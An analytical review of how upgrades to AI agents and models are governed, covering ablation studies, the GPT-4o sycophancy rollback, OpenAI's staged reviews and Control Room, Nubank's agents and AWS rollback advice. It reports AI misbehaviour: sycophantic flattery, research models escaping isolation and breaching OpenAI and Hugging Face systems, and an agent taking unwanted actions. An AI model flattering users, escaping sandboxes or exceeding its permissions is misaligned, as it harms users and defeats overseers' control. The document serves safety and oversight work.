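A sandbox also needs a rule for using its results, because an average score can hide regressions. *SAGE* (2026) compares the old and new skill item by item, and penalises a newly failed item more heavily than it rewards a newly solved one. Across five benchmarks and four models, this rule gave a lower regression rate in 19 of 20 settings than accepting any rise in the average, and the same rate in the other. On OfficeQA with the model DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 42.8% to 0%. A rule that refused every edit would also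 reach 0%, so an operator should also check how much improvement a rule lets through.

Keeping the tester independent of the developer may also help. When Zhang let the model that describes an agent's failures see the agent's design, the regression rate rose from 3.1% to 6.7%.

Static checks alone intercept half of the faulty candidates, which matches the 12 with interface or policy faults. They miss modules that declare the right interface and permissions but behave badly, so 16.7% of activations are unsafe.

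### Finding regressions that appear only under live input

Without shadow deployment, unsafe activation rises to 6.2%, while task success falls only from 67.7% to 67.2%. An operator who tracked only task success would have little reason to keep the shadow stage.

Removing shadow deployment lets through only two more of the 24 faulty candidates, while removing the sandbox lets through four more. Many of the problems that shadow deployment detected were therefore probably in candidates that another stage also stopped.

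Online monitoring can also find such regressions, but only once the new version is acting. Shadow deployment is therefore most valuable where even brief bad behaviour would do serious damage, as with a module that moves a robot arm near people. An operator might reasonably rely on monitoring for a module that sorts incoming email into folders.

### Keeping rollback available

The pipeline relies on monitoring and a recovery check as well as rollback. The success rate falls from 79.6% to 4.2% without rollback, to 52.1% without monitoring, and to 58.3% without the recovery check.

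Without monitoring, the system treats an activated version as stable until it fails outright. By then, a robot may be holding an object in a bad position or may have run out of safe ways to stop, in which case restoring the old module no longer restores safe operation.

The table's row for the recovery check is weak evidence for the size of the check's effect. It shows that removing the check let one more faulty candidate through and lowered rollback success by 21 points, but on the published scores, the check rejected no candidates.

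Two rollback success rates also look odd. The rate without rollback should be zero or undefined, but it is 4.2%. Those successes may be cases where restricting the new version was enough, since Qin and colleagues still allow that. The variant with only static checks lacks both rollback controls and monitoring, yet its rate is 41.7%. Perhaps it kept a basic form of rollback. Otherwise, removing several controls lowered the rate less than removing rollback alone.

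Rollback also can't make up for poor admission if later versions build on the bad one. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, an agent wrote a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, the version-control program. In the next round, it used that skill to write two more, for merging and rearranging lines of work. After the researchers removed the original, both descendants remained, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git-related test tasks. An upgrade manager can limit this problem by recording which versions each new one builds on, so it can withdraw a faulty version and its descendants together.

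### Is monitoring the most important control?

Qin and colleagues write that disabling online monitoring "produces the most severe degradation across all metrics simultaneously". Their table contradicts this. Among the five variants that lack a single control, the one without monitoring is not the worst on any measure:

| Measure | Worst single removal | Result | Result without monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
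| Interception | Sandbox | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| False accepts | Sandbox | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Unsafe activation | Sandbox | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Task success | Rollback | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| Rollback success | Rollback | 4.2% | 52.1% |
| Policy violations | Sandbox | 13.1% | 12.5% |

The paper also concludes that losing the sandbox is less severe than losing monitoring or rollback, and that the sandbox is not the primary safety layer. But the table's results for unsafe activation suggest the opposite. An operator who followed the written conclusion might spend too little on testing before activation.

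Removing monitoring has the second-worst effect on five of the six measures, and it harms rollback much more than removing the sandbox does. The figures support treating monitoring and the sandbox as similarly important for preventing unsafe execution, and monitoring as more important for recovery.

### Most of the variants were never run

Qin and colleagues ran separate experiments only for the full pipeline and naïve upgrade. They calculated the six rows between those two from recorded runs of the full pipeline. To estimate the effect of removing shadow deployment, for example, they assumed that the candidates flagged by the shadow stage had been activated, and used the shadow records to work out how those candidates would have behaved.

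Qin and colleagues defend this method by pointing out that each stage acts on the output of the one before. But a shadow candidate doesn't control the arm, so the records include the consequences of its mistakes only if the parallel simulator reproduced them.

The problem is greater for the sandbox. If the sandbox stops a candidate in the full pipeline, that candidate never reaches the shadow stage or the monitor, so there would be no record of whether they would have caught it. Someone would have to assume the answer. The row with the largest effect on unsafe activation may therefore have the least evidence behind it.

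The table also conflicts with the screening experiment, where the compatibility checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty candidates, the same 75% as the full pipeline. Online monitoring comes much later than those checks, so removing it can't let any of the 18 back in. Yet the table gives an interception rate of 62.5% without monitoring, or 15 of 24, so the rate can't be measuring the same thing in both experiments.

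Task success falls slightly as controls are removed, to 65.8% with only static checks left, then jumps to 72.9% when those are removed too. The static checks might be rejecting candidates that raise success by exceeding their permissions, or the jump might come from comparing a calculated row with a measured one.

It is also unclear how far Qin and colleagues checked the calculations. They report in their method that they re-ran the variant without shadow deployment and the one without monitoring, and that every measure came within 2 percentage points of the calculated value. But when they discuss the paper's weaknesses, they list independent re-runs of those two variants and two others as future work. They may mean that the first re-runs were too limited, but they publish no separate results from those runs. Neither the reported nor the planned re-runs include the variant without the sandbox.

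### Which functions exist at both levels

The ablation of the execution-time layer, by Qin and colleagues, used new runs for each variant. Comparing the two layers shows which protections the upgrade layer duplicates and which it adds:

| Function | Execution-time layer | Upgrade layer |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what may proceed | Capability admission, for each call | Activation gate, for each version |
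| Applying the rules | Policy guard | Policy check |
| Watching for trouble | Execution watcher | Online monitoring |
| Repairing a failure | Recovery manager | Version rollback |
| Asking a person | Human override | Approval before activation |
| Changing a request to fit the rules | Policy guard | None |
| Testing a version before it can act | None | Sandbox evaluation |
| Comparing two versions on live inputs | None | Shadow deployment |
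| Confirming in advance that recovery would work | None | Recovery check |

At both levels, detecting a problem and repairing it are separate jobs. Removing the recovery manager or version rollback leaves detection almost unchanged but prevents most recoveries.

Removing a stage has effects spread across more measures in the upgrade layer than at execution time. Removing the execution-time watcher ends all detection after launch but leaves the interception of unauthorised requests unchanged. Removing an upgrade stage slightly worsens nearly every measure. This may be because a bad version stays installed and keeps causing trouble, whereas a bad call ends. The way Qin and colleagues calculated the rows could also have spread the effects.

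The sandbox, shadow deployment and the recovery check have no execution-time equivalent. They need a period before the new version acts, and two of them also need an older version for comparison. Their rows are therefore the most relevant to the claim that execution-time governance is not enough, but all three rows are calculated.

Neither ablation turns off one whole layer while leaving the other on. The description of naïve upgrade lists the upgrade controls it lacks but omits whether the policy guard and watcher were active. If they were, the main comparison shows that execution-time governance left much of the danger in place. If they weren't, it shows only that some governance is better than none.

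### How far the results can be trusted

All the results come from a simulation with planted faults. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their four compatibility checks may look effective because they designed each kind of fault to trigger one check. They recommend testing the checks on faults that arise by accident in retraining, such as a skill that has learned to satisfy its scoring rule without doing the task properly.

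The thresholds were set before the evaluation, using a separate group of two benign and two faulty candidates per module. Keeping that group out of the evaluation was good practice, but four examples per module are few for setting a boundary between safe and unsafe upgrades.

More random seeds wouldn't solve this problem, because the faulty candidates would still come from the same eight designs. Fifteen seeds give a better estimate of how the pipeline handles those designs, but little evidence of how it would handle a new one.

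Even within the simulation, an unsafe activation rate of 0% has a margin of error. Fifteen runs of six rounds involve 90 candidates. If these are a random sample of the pool, about 39 are benign, and a perfect gate would activate only those. With no unsafe activations out of 39, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 8% at 95% confidence. That is still far below the 60% for naïve upgrade, so the broad advantage holds, but the ranking of individual stages is much less certain.

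### What a decisive experiment would need

Testing the central claim requires four conditions: no governance, the execution-time layer alone, the upgrade layer alone, and both layers together. All four should receive the same candidates in the same order. The important comparison is between the execution-time layer alone and both layers together, because it measures what upgrade controls add to a system that already checks every action.

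The researchers would have to run every variant, including the one without the sandbox, to determine which stage provides which protection. They should also remove stages in pairs. Suppose the sandbox and shadow deployment each catch 80% of a certain fault, independently. With both in place, 4% of such faults get through, and with only one, 20% do. Removing one stage at a time would therefore suggest that each contributes only 16 percentage points, although removing both lets every such fault through.

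The candidates should come from people who didn't design the checks and should include modules that have clearly lost the ability to recover. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, a standard calculation gives about 120 activated versions per variant to distinguish an unsafe activation rate of 6.2% from zero, and about 3,600 per variant to distinguish the sandbox's 12.5% from monitoring's 10.4%. Comparing the same candidates under both variants might reduce the second number.

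Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as safe. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) proposes a common benchmark for robot governance and applies it to four planners in simulated homes. Of its 125 scenarios, 25 change a capability mid-task, for instance by giving it a new version or different permissions. The planner with governance checks detected every change and never exceeded the new permissions. The other three detected 40% to 68% of the changes and had violation rates of 28% to 50%.

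The governed planner completed 80% of the tasks in those 25 scenarios, while the others completed all of them. Across the whole benchmark, it completed 69.6%, against 88.0% to 89.6% for the others. The benchmark therefore includes the principle that a system shouldn't earn a high safety score by refusing everything, and a decisive experiment should do the same.

Qin and colleagues derived the benchmark's correct answers from their own table of permissions, and they recommend that independent experts check such tables in future. The benchmark tests how a planner responds after a capability has changed, not which upgrade stage should have stopped the change. It could supply scenarios and scoring for the larger experiment, but could not replace it.

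Finally, some of the trials need a real robot. For the upgrade pipeline, Qin and colleagues suggest a pilot with one kind of module, two or three candidates and one deployment profile. That would be far too small to compare the stages, but it could show whether a physical arm can switch back to its old module while holding something.

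## How do AI developers apply these controls?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The fault was in a chatbot's answers rather than an agent's use of tools, but the update went through tests, a small trial, monitoring and a rollback. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened.

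### How the GPT-4o update reached users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal, a score for the model's answers that training uses to make high-scoring answers more likely. The new signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

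| Stage | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Ran offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Expert review | Had experienced staff talk with the model | Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Small trial | Ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users | The users who tried the new version seemed to like it |
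| Activation | Weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable figures | Launched the update |
| Monitoring | Watched early usage and feedback for two days | Saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving |
| Rollback | Changed the instructions on Sunday night, then restored the old model | The full rollback took about 24 hours |

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model gradually, to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back overnight and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday.

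Changing the prompt first was sensible because it took effect sooner. But a new prompt is also an upgrade, so OpenAI briefly ran a third version that it had little time to test.

Many users had the faulty model for about four days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Restoring the old model couldn't undo the advice users had already received.

### Where OpenAI could have stopped it

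The interface and policy checks would have found nothing, because the update didn't change how other software calls the model or what the model is allowed to do. A behavioural check could have caught the problem if it had measured sycophancy.

The fault was foreseeable. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had not yet turned any of this work into a test that new versions had to pass. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

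The A/B test judged the new version partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a kind of signal that had probably helped make the model sycophantic. A larger trial would have measured users' immediate approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the model deserved that approval. A canary release needs at least one measure that the developers did not use as a training target.

The activation decision was the last chance to stop the update. OpenAI now says the launch was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid more attention to the testers. It has committed to blocking launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The update would have passed the fixed thresholds that Qin and colleagues favour, because nobody had set one for sycophancy.

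A veto based on testers' impressions would have stopped the update, but it could also stop good ones. OpenAI gives no figures on how often its testers had similar doubts about versions that turned out well, so the number of good updates the new rule would block is unknown.

OpenAI also decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

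A filter that checks one answer at a time would probably have missed most of the problem, which was that the new version agreed with people more often and more strongly than the previous one. The filter might have blocked the worst replies, such as one encouraging a dangerous impulse, but a single warm reply breaks no rule. The case therefore supports the claim that execution-time governance is not enough, although the upgrade controls also failed until monitoring began.

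### Reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's current process, which has three stages: research, use by employees and release to outside users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

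A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), details the safeguards at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Employees then start using the model, which has access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Isolation provides less protection at this stage, so the model's own behaviour and the checks on its actions matter more.

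Some of these measures decide what happens to a version, and others control what a version does while it is running:

| Measure | What it acts on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review | A version | Decides whether a model may move to the next stage |
| Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour | A version | Provide evidence before employees use the model |
| Replays of past sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | A version | Measure how a new model tends to behave in realistic work |
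| Tests by outside parties | A version | Examine the most capable models before public release |
| Classifiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons | Single requests and actions | Block dangerous ones |
| Auto-Review | A single action | Refers a risky action by Codex back to the employee |
| Isolation from the internet | Every action by a research model | Limits what the model can reach |
| Control Room | A running research job | Stops the model's output on request |

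Monitoring is part of both execution-time governance and upgrade control. It can interrupt a model at work, and reviewers also examine the alerts raised during staff use before they release the model to the public. Qin and colleagues similarly reuse the execution watcher's data to judge a version.

Having staff use a new version first works much like a canary release. It limits how many people a bad version can affect, but employees may not use a model as the public does. After the GPT-4o case, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main concern of its safety work. A trial among engineers who mostly write code could miss a fault that appears in such conversations.

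The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets stricter conditions for models that could cause severe harm. If a model reaches a "High" capability threshold, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. If it reaches a "Critical" threshold, the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. OpenAI explained at the time that a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends whether to deploy it. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

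Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published safety policies. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared them with OpenAI's in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three companies planned to evaluate their models during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development or deployment if their safeguards were inadequate.

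These policies apply to model versions, but a capability threshold concerns what a model could help someone do, while a regression test compares the model with its predecessor. GPT-4o could stay below every such threshold and still become more sycophantic, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

Anthropic's product controls also fall into both layers. Auto mode in Claude Code evaluates individual actions, while the gradual shift of traffic to a new release of Claude Research applies to versions. Ge and colleagues add that users complained that Claude Research missed information that was easy to find. Until the team began recording what the agent did at each step, it couldn't tell whether the cause was poor search queries, bad choices of sources or failing tools. A success rate can show that an upgrade made an agent worse, but developers need these records to find what to fix.

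### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It brings together the evidence, of which a test score is only one part. For a new version of a customer-service agent, the case might argue that the agent can't issue large refunds, that tests found no increase in duplicate refunds, and that staff can restore the old version within minutes. Each claim would need its own evidence, and an upgrade could invalidate any of the claims.

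In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and so before the developer has a finished candidate. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new abilities can appear at each level of capability, which makes it hard to keep the arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

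The evidence would have to come from several methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, deployment simulation, and adversarial audits, in which testers search for misbehaviour.

### When a candidate can act during its tests

Qin and colleagues' pipeline relies on the assumption that a candidate in the sandbox can't affect anything outside it. That assumption is reasonable for a narrow grasping module, but it no longer holds for the most capable language models.

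In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and compromised part of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had no plan to release the main model involved, so no decision about version admission could have prevented the damage. OpenAI needed controls on the model's actions during testing.

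OpenAI has since changed how it trains and tests such models. 日本時事新聞 describes three nested barriers between a research model and the internet, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models that keep trying to get through them. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work.

In a second breach, on 20 September, monitors detected a research agent's limited internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap.

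The Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It works through the system that runs the models, so it can stop a program even if the researcher didn't include a stop function. If the Control Room fails, output from frontier research models also stops. Qin and colleagues chose the same default for their execution-time layer.

The 35 seconds start when a person or system gives the order to stop. In the September breach, most of the delay came between detection and the decision to stop, so an automatic pause may save more time than a faster switch. Halting is also much simpler than rolling back a version. The GPT-4o rollback took about a day because the old model had to take over the traffic, whereas a research job can simply stop.

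### A model that staff stopped using, then used again

In another case, OpenAI applied upgrade controls while staff were using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During a limited trial among employees, the model took unwanted actions that pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

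In some of the failures, each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence did not. Rules that judge one action at a time can miss such failures, as Kaptein and colleagues pointed out. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. The company also turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.

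Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and reviewers rated the missed actions as low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

The replay is useful evidence that the repair worked on known failures, but it can't show how the safeguards handle new ones. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model may not have attempted the same actions in the replay. The limited trial was probably the more important protection, because few people were using the model when its faults appeared.

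### A bank's customer-support agents

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* describes support agents at Nubank, a digital bank. One of them answers questions about where a customer's card is. The baseline version of this agent could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person. Nubank then tried ten variants. Offline tests had already eliminated weaker ones, and each of the ten started with 1% of the traffic.

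The team measured satisfaction with a survey after each conversation, which asks how likely the customer is to recommend the company. It also measured the self-service rate, the share of customers who got help without a human agent. The results for all five of Nubank's agents, in percentage points, were:

| Agent | Change in satisfaction score | Change in self-service rate | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
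|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explanation | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

A team can raise the satisfaction score by sending difficult customers to human staff, but this lowers the self-service rate. Both measures rose for four of the agents, so these transfers can't explain their gains. But the large improvement for card delivery came from giving a very limited agent new tools and procedures, including the ability to reissue a card, so it doesn't measure how much the upgrade controls contributed.

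Comparing offline results with customer outcomes is a better test of those controls. Variants that failed fewer offline tests generally earned higher customer satisfaction. The best two cut the failure rate by about 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by about 37, while one with little offline improvement brought almost no gain. However, the comparison covers only ten variants of one agent, and later variants tended to have more features. Because the outcome was customer satisfaction, the comparison also can't show whether the tests would catch an unsafe version.

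The tests themselves make mistakes. Nubank used a language model as a judge and compared its verdicts with the majority view of three analysts. After the judge's instructions were automatically improved, its accuracy on the four reported tests ranged from 73% to 89%. The lowest score was on whether the agent had checked the delivery data properly, where always guessing the more common answer would have been right 57% of the time. Such a judge can still compare versions if it makes similar mistakes about each, but a new model with a different writing style could change the mistakes it makes.

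A model upgrade can change how an otherwise unchanged agent behaves, as Nubank found when it replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5. GPT-4.1 had looked up the customer's data before answering without being told to. GPT-5 often skipped the look-up because it followed instructions more strictly. The team restored the behaviour by adding one instruction that required the look-up.

With that correction, the GPT-5 variant failed less often in every test category except conciseness, and it did better with real customers. The team could reasonably accept longer answers as a small regression. Skipping the look-up was more serious because the agent might have told customers something false about their cards.

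Nubank runs its full set of tests before changing the model, but not after every small correction to a prompt. The team argues that changing one step of a procedure doesn't require retesting the whole prompt. Skipping the full tests speeds up daily work, and a narrow correction is less likely to cause trouble than the general rules that damaged one of Commey's models. But a language model processes the whole prompt at once, so a correction to one step can affect another. Running the full set at regular intervals would catch some of those effects.

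The bank also has protections that work whichever version is active. The software behind the card-reissue tool is designed to produce the same result whether the agent sends a request once or repeats it. The customer-service agent that refunded people twice needed this kind of protection. The bank's agent also passes the conversation to a person when it lacks data or has low confidence in its answer. The paper explains in detail how a version enters service but describes no procedure for rolling one back.

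### Practising the rollback

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives rollback more attention in its advice to companies that build agents. Its *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* recommends putting every change through the same automated process, which packages the code, prompts and settings together, runs behavioural tests and a security scan, and then releases the version gradually.

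The tests measure how often the agent completes its tasks, invents facts and chooses the right tool. A result outside the threshold blocks the release. AWS suggests setting the first thresholds at the current agent's level and tightening them as the agent improves. The gate then compares the new version with the old one, which it did not do with Maiorano's fixed thresholds.

After release, an alarm should automatically trigger a rollback that aims to restore the old version within minutes. AWS also advises teams to trigger a rollback deliberately while checking the release process, because an untried procedure may fail in an emergency. Such a drill could reveal that the copy of the old version is missing or that the old version can no longer read the database, and it would reveal more with tasks in progress than on an idle system.

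AWS presents daily improvements as a realistic goal, but daily releases may leave too little time for monitoring. A canary that receives 100 requests a day can need more than two days to detect a regression. A team that releases every day would then replace each version before collecting enough evidence to judge it. The team could release less often or send more traffic to the new version, which would expose more customers to any regression.

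The page gives advice without measurements of how well it works, and much of the advice concerns AWS's own products. Across the field, Ge and colleagues found many controlled evaluations of agent software but much less evidence from real engineering work or long periods of operation.

### When the provider changes the model

Most companies that run agents rent the model from a provider, so the provider controls part of each upgrade. These customers can still control the prompts, tools, permissions and tests, and decide when to hand a task to a person. If the provider offers dated versions of a model, customers can also choose when to move to a newer one, as long as the old one remains available.

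Operators can't keep a rented model running after the provider retires it. The registry may still list the old version of the agent, with its prompt and tools, but that version won't work without its model. The operator then has to switch to another model, which is a new upgrade with its own risks. Nubank keeps separate test results for each model it uses. An operator with such results for a second provider's model would at least know how the replacement compares before needing it.

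The prompt and the model also have to change together. Nubank's extra instruction suited GPT-5, and a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. An operator who returns to an older model but keeps the newer prompt may be running a combination that nobody has tested.

Customers have even less control when a provider updates a model under the same name. OpenAI did not announce the sycophantic update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later acknowledged that it had explained too little in the release notes. ChatGPT users could complain, but only OpenAI could restore the earlier model. An operator can only send regular test requests to detect such a change and use the permissions it controls to limit the damage.

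A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids this problem because it keeps a copy of the model. But it has to maintain the system itself, and an old model may have weaknesses that developers have fixed in newer ones.

### Laws that depend on what has changed

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The plan sets out the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each. Both rules make upgrades easier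 for developers who plan them and their tests in advance, which is hard to do when a supplier may change the model without notice. Legal duties can also apply to versions that the public never uses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU Act and a California law, applies mainly to OpenAI's released models, but in some cases also to internal ones that might circumvent human oversight.
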